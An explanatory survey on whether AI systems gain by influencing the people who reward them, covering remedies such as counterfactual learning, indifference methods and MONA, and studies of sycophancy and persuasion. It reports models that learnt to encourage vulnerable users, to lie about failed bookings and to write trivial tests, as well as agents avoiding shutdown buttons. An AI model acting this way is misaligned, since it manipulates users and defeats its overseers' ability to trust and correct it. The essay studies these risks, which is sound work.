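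One proposal is that a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant instead of aiming to satisfy preferences. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone values. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without claiming to know which option is best. It lets their values change through acceptable forms of exploration, reflection, deliberate effort or drift, without manipulating or restricting them. Developers could train a system this way using people's judgements about what good assistance looks like.

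This is more useful for describing the goal than for deciding hard cases. "Acceptable" and "manipulates" rely on the distinction between legitimate and illegitimate change, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to draw it. They also hold that an assistant should respect people's autonomy, but that a person's values can take priority over their immediate requests. The assistant could cite the first principle for ordering Alice's fast food and the second for refusing. Appealing to self-determination doesn't help much either, because Alice exercised it both when she restricted her later choices and when she tried to remove the restriction.

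Philosophers have suggested tests for the related question of when an institution may nudge people towards certain choices. Carroll and colleagues discuss one by L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein, who consider a nudge legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Bob would pass this test after his conversion. Richard Pettigrew requires people to approve of the nudge both before and after it. This protects Bob, but it lets tired Diana block a nudge she would later be glad of. Unambiguous desirability extends Pettigrew's test to an AI's whole policy and is cautious for the same reason.

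The rule in *Constructive Alignment* against making a person's beliefs less accurate can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, which is impossible from the numbers alone. It would stop the AI from teaching Bob false theories, but would let the trainer tell Diana truthfully how she is likely to feel after a workout.

The rule still lets an AI steer people by choosing which true things to say, so a designer would also need to know how it chose them. For example, if a robot mentions that the floors are dusty, the designer could ask whether it would still have mentioned the dust if making dinner had been easier than cleaning.

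Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society will have to decide collectively what makes a good assistant. But a society's values can change too, and Carroll and colleagues suggest the DR-MDP could describe this, with θ representing a group's combined preferences. If AI systems helped change those preferences, the group would have to decide whether to judge the systems by the standards it held before the change or after it.

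## Methods for removing the incentive to influence

After deciding whose judgement should count, a designer still has to stop the AI from gaining by changing that judgement. Most proposed methods score the AI on something other than what the person actually comes to want. This removes the AI's incentive to influence the person, but it can make the AI harder to correct.

### Counterfactual learning

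Suppose a designer tells a new agent to maximise the reward function written in an envelope. If somebody wrote it an hour ago, the agent can only find out what it is, so the learning process is uninfluenceable. If somebody is going to write it in an hour, the agent can write its own first, so the process is biased. Armstrong and colleagues solve this by telling the agent to maximise the reward function that somebody would have written in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but it learns nothing from this about what would otherwise have been there.

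The same change works for any learning process ρ. The designer adds a default policy π₀, which the agent never has to follow, and then builds a new process in three steps:

1. For each environment μ, work out which complete histories the default policy could lead to, and how likely each one is.
2. Apply ρ to each of these histories to find the reward functions the agent would have learnt.
3. Average the results, weighted by the probabilities of the histories.

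This gives a rule η that depends only on the environment:

P(R | η, μ) = Σₕ P(h | π₀, μ) · P(R | h, ρ)

The agent's real policy does not appear in the formula, so the new process is uninfluenceable for any original process ρ. This rules out both bias and influence without bias.

In the example of the child whose parents give unrelated answers, if the default policy is to ask the mother, the rule η now selects R_B in BB and BD, and R_D in DB and DD. If the child asks its father and hears "doctor", BD and DD remain, so R_B and R_D are still equally likely and the child has learned nothing about which reward is correct.

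The default for the household robot that could set its own switch would be to wait for its owner. A coin toss is not evidence of what the owner would have chosen, so the robot now prefers to wait. If it could tell from a recipe open on the kitchen table that its owner was going to choose cooking, it could start cooking right away.

Doing nothing is the simplest default, but it fails when people say what they want only if the agent asks. If the child's default is to ask nobody, and the original process then leaves the child undecided, the child will stay undecided in every environment. Another natural default is a pure learner, a policy that only tries to find out what the person wants and so has no reason to prefer one answer to another. Running a pure learner could be dangerous, because it might do anything to get information, but here the agent only has to reason about it. The designer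 must still define it carefully, because if the hypothetical learner would use threats, the real agent will pursue whatever the person would have said under threat.

The agent also has to know what the default policy would have led to, and nobody can check this once the agent has done something else. Everitt and colleagues argue that an agent can estimate it if people update its reward function through stable causal mechanisms that the agent can learn about and that work the same way in the real and imagined worlds. They consider it an advantage over CIRL that the designer doesn't have to specify how a person's behaviour depends on what they want.

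The calculation can take a lot of computing power, however, and the agent may ignore a real correction. Suppose the default is to do nothing, and the owner tells a robot to stop vacuuming at midnight. The owner would never have said this to a robot that was switched off, so the order need not change the robot's reward function. Everitt and colleagues also warn that an agent with an uninfluenceable process still has an incentive to gather information, and might forcefully interrogate the user to get it.

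### The gridworld experiment

Armstrong and colleagues tested counterfactual learning on the grid where the child looks for its parents, which is four squares wide and three high. An episode ends when the agent reaches the money or the stethoscope, walks into a wall or has taken ten steps. The agent can be certain of R_B, certain of R_D or evenly divided between them, so there are 12 × 3 = 36 states, one for each combination of position and belief. The researchers trained the agents by Q-learning with a 10% exploration rate and repeated the training 1,000 times for each set-up.

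The standard agent takes its reward function from whichever parent it reaches first. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to go east three times, which takes it to the mother and then into the wall, so its reward function is the one the mother would name. In the table, both agents' scores are based on the mother's answer.

| What the agent knows at the start | What the standard agent does | Value it expects | Its actual score | What the counterfactual agent does | Its actual score |
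|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope at once | 0.9 |
| The answers are unrelated | Asks the father and does what he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | Asks the mother and does what she says | 5.0 |
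| The parents agree, but the agent doesn't know on what | Asks the father and does what he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | Asks the father and does what he says | 5.2 |

When the parents disagree, both agents can predict what the mother will say. The counterfactual agent can act on that prediction alone. The standard agent's reward function doesn't change until the agent hears her answer, so the agent walks to her and back, which lowers its reward by 0.4.

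The standard agent fails worst when it knows that both parents will say "doctor". If it asked its father, it would earn only 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If it asks nobody, it keeps even odds on the two reward functions and values the money at 5, so it goes straight to the money. The process would be unbiased in the one-turn version of the example because the parents give the same answer, but it is biased on the grid because the agent can avoid asking.

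When the parents' answers are unrelated, the father contradicts the mother half the time. The standard agent scores −0.3 in those cases, so it averages 2.45, below its own estimate of 5.2.

The comparison assumes that the mother is right. If the father were right, the standard agent would score 5.2 in the unrelated case, and the counterfactual agent would score 2.25. The agents also didn't have to do the hardest part of the method, which is working out what the default policy would have led to, because Armstrong and colleagues had already reduced this to the mother's answer.

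### An algebraic repair

In an appendix, Armstrong and colleagues show how to remove bias by arithmetic. This method also needs a default policy, which gives an expected reward function at every point in a history. Each time the agent acts, the designer takes the expected reward function before the action and subtracts its average over the possible observations afterwards. The designer then adds the result to every reward function the agent might learn from that point on. This keeps the expected reward function the same on average, whatever the agent does.

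In one example, an agent can take an action that makes it learn the reward function R for certain, or an action that makes it learn either R or R′ depending on a fair coin flip. The default policy takes the first action, so the expected reward function is R. After the coin action, the average would be ½R + ½R′, so the designer has to add ½R − ½R′ to both results to bring the average back to R.

| What happens | Reward function before the repair | Reward function after the repair |
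|---|---|---|
| The agent takes the default action | R | R |
| The agent uses the coin, which picks R | R | 3/2 R − ½R′ |
| The agent uses the coin, which picks R′ | R′ | ½R + ½R′ |

The coin's two repaired results average to R, so the process is unbiased. But the function 3/2 R − ½R′ is not a mixture of the original two reward functions, because it gives R′ a negative weight. This is the same odd penalty found in the reward functions constructed for Theorem 4.

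The repair removes bias but not influence. When the parents' answers are unrelated, the child's learning process is already unbiased, so the repair adds nothing and the child still goes to the closer parent. The chess agent would also still swap its goals and lose on purpose.

### Making the agent indifferent

Other methods adjust the agent's rewards so that it is indifferent to whether some event happens. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe several of these in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, and stress that a designer can use them without fully understanding the reward function. Their example is a robot at a concert venue that decides at the door who gets an "18 and over" wristband, and later serves drinks at the bar.

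Half the guests are old enough to drink, and the robot can guess a guest's age group correctly two times out of three. It can also ask for identification, which lowers its reward by 1. Staff recheck 1% of the guests it didn't ask, and the robot loses 1 if they find a mistake. At the bar, it gains 1 for serving somebody with a wristband and loses 1 for serving somebody without one.

If the robot worked only at the door, it would give wristbands to the guests who look old enough. Because it also works at the bar, it gives everybody a wristband. It expects to earn 0.99 per guest this way, compared with about 0.50 if it judges by looks.

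Armstrong and O'Rourke's first remedy is a form of counterfactual learning. The bar reward depends on whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had asked everybody for identification, which amounts to whether the guest is old enough. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are old enough. Asking everybody for identification is the default policy, and following it would be bad, with an expected reward of −1, but it is needed only to define the reward correctly.

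This method stops both bias and influence without bias, but people can no longer control the robot through the real wristbands. If a staff member took a wristband from a drunk adult, the robot would still have reason to serve that adult. Armstrong and O'Rourke say the method isn't useful when people want to control the agent through the actual event.

Another method keeps that control by rewarding the robot at the bar only for guests whose identification the staff have checked. It gains 1 for serving a checked adult and loses 1 for serving a checked teenager. The robot can't affect whom the staff check, so it gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands. It also can't be sure that a particular guest hasn't been checked, so it has to treat every guest as someone who may count. The designer has to find an event that the agent can neither affect nor rule out. If the robot learnt that no staff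 were working that night, it would have no incentive to serve adults rather than teenagers.

The designer can get the same behaviour by giving the robot a constant reward whenever the staff don't check. The robot then acts as if the staff always check, because its actions can't change its reward when they don't.

Corrective rewards are meant for an agent that should follow one reward function, R, until a certain time and another, R′, afterwards. At the changeover, the agent receives a one-off payment:

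C = V*(R) − V(R′)

V*(R) is the highest reward the agent could still have expected under R, and V(R′) is the reward it now expects under R′. The compensating reward cancels whatever the agent stood to gain or lose from the change from R to R′. The concert robot therefore gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough, and later serves anyone who has one.

Suppose the household robot tidies until its owner comes home and then does whatever job the owner sets. With a corrective reward, it has no reason to push the owner towards an easy job or to choose the job by tossing a coin. But it also has no reason to learn which job is coming or prepare for it. Like the robot whose two jobs had been made equally rewarding, it would still talk its owner into choosing the cooking job if that made the tidying easier.

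The compensatory reward is also fragile, since the agent would expect to lose nothing by deleting it. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest making the arrangement more stable by cancelling slightly less than all of V(R′), though this would leave the agent with a small motive to prefer an easy R′.

The timing of such compensatory rewards also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a simple version of indifference, in which a robot's reward for shutting down equals the reward it would expect if it carried on after reaching its shutdown button. This doesn't necessarily stop the robot from avoiding the button beforehand, or from turning itself into an agent without one. The paper suggests basing the reward for shutting down on what the robot would expect if it avoided shutdown.

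### Removing the causal path

Everitt and colleagues use causal diagrams to identify an agent's incentives. An agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that variable, to the reward it is trying to maximise. Their designs remove the paths that run through the reward function.

These designs have been compared in a gridworld where the agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. The agent can get the function corrected by visiting the user, or change it directly by stepping on certain squares.

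| Agent | How it chooses its actions | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Counts whatever reward its future reward functions will give | Makes both rocks and diamonds score, and collects both |
| Current reward, expecting to change | Uses its present reward function, and knows that its future self may use another | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Current reward, ignoring change | Uses its present reward function, and plans as if its future self will too | Lets the user correct it, then gathers diamonds |
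| Direct learner | Tries to infer what the user wants, as in CIRL | Visits the user as soon as possible, then gathers diamonds |
| Counterfactual | Uses the reward function it would have had if it had gone to the user and stayed there | Gathers diamonds |

The agent that ignores future changes to its reward function has no reason to bias or randomise that function. But it can't prepare for a correction, and may have to undo its own work, for example by clearing rocks out of the goal area to make room for diamonds. The robot that cooked and then abandoned its plan to wash had the same problem.

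The guarantee also requires that the reward function affect the world only through what the agent does. This could fail if other people can inspect the reward function, since the agent might then change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process humans can modify at run time will almost certainly be biased, and they suggest looking for compromises that are almost unbiased but easier to specify and modify. Everitt and colleagues offer one possible compromise. They give the agent an uninfluenceable learning process but have it plan as if nobody will ever change that process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can then replace the process without the agent resisting. The whole arrangement would still be biased by the 2020 definition, because the agent's actions could affect whether the user steps in, but the agent wouldn't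 plan to exploit this.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) applies the idea to what it calls delicate parts of the world, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. A person's political beliefs are one example. The designer first estimates how the delicate part would develop if the agent took some default action. The agent then scores each of its options as if the delicate part had developed that way. A recommender system, for instance, would choose articles as if its choices had no effect on the user's tastes.

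In a simple test, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent would have to push them into a river to get past. An ordinary agent pushes them. An agent with a path-specific objective scores the short route as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long route. If a random move accidentally knocks the person into the river, it then takes the short route.

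Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users became more interested in whatever they saw. Three versions of the method changed users' tastes less than ordinary training did, without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. Tastes still drifted, since even random recommendations changed them somewhat. Accurate recommendations changed them faster because users saw the same topics more often.

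The method therefore removes the motive for both bias and influence without bias, but the person may still change as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues say it is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They add that earlier methods implicitly make the same assumption, and they count counterfactual learning as a special case of their own method. Carroll and colleagues consider the method close to their natural shifts objective, under which the AI still turns Derek into an unhappy poet.

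The designer also needs to know how the delicate part would have developed. Farquhar and colleagues show that experiments alone can't establish this for effects that take more than one step, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions.

### Planning less far ahead

Influence often increases an agent's reward only after a delay, so a designer might shorten the agent's planning horizon. Carroll and colleagues find that this can help, because an agent that plans only two turns ahead cannot learn a manipulation that takes five turns. The agent may also have too little time to regain the reward it gives up while influencing someone, as in Bob's case.

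But a system with a short horizon also ignores the delayed harms of influence. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, clickbait gets more engagement immediately but makes users lose trust in the recommendations. A system that plans one turn ahead always shows clickbait, while one that plans further ahead avoids it. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

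Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to combine a short horizon with some foresight. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". After each step, an overseer estimates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. Training then maximises only the immediate reward plus this rating:

r = r_immediate + r_approval

The overseer must rate the action without seeing what it leads to. An action that sets up a later gain therefore gets no higher rating for doing so unless the overseer already expects it to be useful.

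In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for correct tests, even if they covered the problem poorly, and then for a program that passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learnt to write tests that all had the same correct output, so a trivial program would pass. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

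The household robot's coin toss is also a plan with two steps, because the robot gains from the toss only when it starts work. MONA removes the incentive for the toss, as it does for a speech that makes the owner want an easier job later. But the robot can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its present rewards, including the overseer's approval, but not future ones. For example, MONA can't stop a chatbot from flattering its users in a single answer. If the overseer bases approval on observed outcomes, the agent can again gain from plans with several steps.

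A MONA agent also won't learn excellent strategies that its overseer can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues compare these to a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players until after the game. In January 2025, they proposed the method for future AI with strongly superhuman abilities, but did not recommend it for the systems of the day, whose risks they thought were limited. Even in future AI, it would only stop training from rewarding manipulation that takes several steps. A model might still manipulate people because of a character it had acquired in some other way.

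## Evidence from trained systems and their users

A trained system gains by influencing people only if it can change what they think or want, its training rewards it for doing so, and the people it has changed then give it better feedback. Most studies test only one of these conditions. For example, a chatbot that is told to persuade people may change many minds without receiving a reward for it.

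### Simulated users

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation with all three conditions built in. On each of ten turns, a recommender system offers a user a selection of items and the user picks one. The user's tastes are represented as a direction on a circle, and items closer to that direction earn more engagement. Users gradually adopt tastes that they expect the system to satisfy. All users' tastes start near 130°, but the simulation is designed so that users choose more predictably around 80° and 270°, where a system can therefore get more engagement from them.

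A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement moved users' tastes far from where they started and made them more alike. A recommender that looked only one turn ahead had the same but weaker effect. The table shows how the users' choices score under three different sets of tastes.

| What the recommender maximised | Score by users' tastes at the time | Score by their initial tastes | Score by the tastes they would have had with random recommendations |
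|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement on the next turn | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| The sum of all three scores over the long term | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second recommender got the most engagement from items that its users would originally have found worthless. The third got less engagement but kept users' preferences closer to what they would otherwise have been. It still did so when the researchers trained it on a model of users learnt from past choices, so a company might be able to predict such shifts from its own records before releasing a system. However, Carroll and colleagues assumed they knew how tastes lead to choices, and they deliberately chose a setting where shifting preferences would increase engagement. They note that this may not be true in real settings.

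Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, did a similar experiment with language models. They started with a safety-trained version of Llama 3, let it talk to simulated users who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, retrained it on those ratings, and repeated the process. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal, agreeing with extreme political views, and claiming that failed travel bookings had gone through.

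The researchers then changed the therapy conversations so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learnt to recognise these users and give them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so tests that average over all users could miss this behaviour.

In the therapy and political conversations, the model earned approval by endorsing what users already wanted or believed. In a third setting, users were undecided about doing something harmful, such as trying smoking, and the model gained by changing their minds. Users who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues assumed this rise in ratings, and they call the set-up unrealistic.

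The attempted remedies had mixed results. Safety examples had little effect even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. When a second model filtered out harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but learnt to talk users out of the trip. In this case, blocking a deception led the model to change what users wanted instead.

### The withdrawn update to GPT-4o

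A few months later, a similar reward signal contributed to sycophancy in a model with real users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that the company released on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw on 28 April. Its training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

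OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users excessively. It thought user ratings had probably made the problem worse because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. Before the release, a small number of users had tried the model and liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to release the model.

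OpenAI's first announcement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. If 2% of them were as easy to exploit as the simulated minority, that would be 10 million people.

This case is good evidence that training on ratings can reward a system for pleasing people, but weaker evidence that it rewards a system for changing them. Someone who enjoys flattery may approve of the first answer without changing their mind. OpenAI's account covers ratings and usage, but not whether users' beliefs changed.

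### How agreement affects users

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 language models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than other humans did. They then measured changes in users in three experiments with 2,405 participants in total.

In one experiment from Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who got the agreeable version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers about 9% higher and were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again.

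The other two experiments, in which people imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict, produced larger differences of 2.04 and 1.53 points in how right they felt. Telling participants that the advice came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect on their judgement.

All three experiments compared approval with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, because people often took neutral answers as approval, so some of the difference may come from the critical model making people doubt themselves. The results also don't show whether people gave higher ratings because their views had changed or because they liked being told they were right. To separate these explanations, researchers could later give both groups an identical new answer and compare the ratings.

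*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) suggests that an assistant trying to be helpful can make users more confident without telling them anything false, because it may offer examples that fit what they already suspect. If users take these examples for a fair sample of the world, even perfectly rational updating will raise their confidence without bringing them closer to the truth. The robot that mistook a leading question for a neutral one made the same error. In one experiment, 105 participants used GPT with its default behaviour while trying to work out a rule behind some numbers. Their confidence in their own hypotheses rose by an average of 5.4 points over three rounds.

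### Deliberate persuasion

The best evidence that AI systems can change people's views comes from experiments in which researchers instructed the systems to do so. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their support for a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their support again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

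Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised support by 8.3 points compared with the control group. AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Their advantage seems to come from how much information they can provide, since they made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human writing speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against them.

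The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants donate some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers.

In September 2026, the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

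These systems were following instructions, so the experiments do not show that training on feedback produces persuasion. But they give some idea of what training on ratings would reinforce. Slowing the AI down made it less persuasive and lowered people's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learnt. People's judgements of whether a persuader had lied were almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false. A system trained on such ratings might therefore be penalised little for making false claims.

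### Repeated use

Regular use of an AI may influence people's preferences more than a single conversation does. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports two experiments in which sharing emotions with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. They chose immediately after the conversation, so the change may not have lasted. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), whose title is its main finding, followed people through 12 sessions over three weeks.

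Both changes could lead people to use AI more, so a company that rewarded its system for frequent use could end up rewarding it for causing these changes. However, neither experiment trained a system this way, and people who prefer talking to an AI don't necessarily rate its answers higher.

### How to test for influence without bias

None of these studies set out to test for influence without bias. Most of them looked for a change in a particular direction.

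| Study | What it measured | Direction of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | Simulated preferences and engagement | Towards tastes that earned more engagement |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated ratings and actions | Towards whatever earned approval |
| OpenAI | Real ratings and usage | The model became more agreeable |
| Cheng and colleagues | Beliefs, intentions and ratings | Towards the user's own side of a conflict |
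| *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* | Confidence in a belief | Towards the user's own hypothesis |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Stated attitudes, donations and ratings | Towards the position or charity the researchers had assigned |
| *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* | Choice between an AI and a human | Towards the AI |
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | Feelings about contact with people | Towards finding it harder and less satisfying |

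A test for influence without bias would randomly assign people to use a system or go without it, and compare the spread of their final preferences as well as the average. Suppose undecided people left alone end up between 40 and 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, while a system that can serve firm preferences more easily persuades half its users to move to 90 and the other half to move to 10. Both groups average 50, but the users' preferences are much more spread out.

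The simulated recommender study comes closest to testing for influence without bias, because it compares whole distributions of preferences with those under random recommendations. The average preference also shifted in the simulation. If two regions had been equally profitable and equally far from the users' starting point, the recommender might have split its users between them and left the average unchanged.

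Other work looks at how extreme people's views become. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites a 2025 preprint by Steve Rathje and colleagues, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. The spread of views would grow if people on both sides of an issue became more extreme and narrow if both sides became more moderate, but the average might stay the same in either case.

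The spread is not a very sensitive measure, though. Suppose a coin flip for each person decides whether an AI argues for or against a policy, and the AI moves people 12.9 points toward the side it argues. That is the immediate effect Hackenburg and colleagues found among the people they later surveyed again. If people's views start with a standard deviation of 25 points, and the coin flips are independent of those views, the standard deviation rises only to about 28. With the 1.9 points that remained months later, it would rise to less than 25.1.

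Comparing spreads can also miss influence completely. If half of a system's users start at 20 and half at 80, and the system moves each user to 20 or 80 at random, the average and the spread stay the same even though half of the users have switched sides. Researchers could detect this by asking people for their positions at both the start and the end, and checking whether the first answer predicts the last one less well among users than in the control group.

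A wider spread can also come from honest help. If people try two activities and discover which they like, their preferences become firmer, just as looking at a coin that has landed reveals which reward function applies. To distinguish this discovery from steering, researchers could randomise which activity the assistant recommends first and let everybody try both. If people end up preferring the one it recommended first, the assistant has influenced them, even if the two preferences remain equally common overall.

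Randomising the recommendation also makes the effect easier to see. In the policy example, people given the AI's arguments for the policy would end up 25.8 points more supportive than those given its arguments against it, and would still be 3.8 points more supportive months later. But this would show only that a system can influence people without bias. To find out whether feedback teaches a system to do this, researchers would have to let it choose its own recommendations and compare its effects on users before and after training on their ratings.
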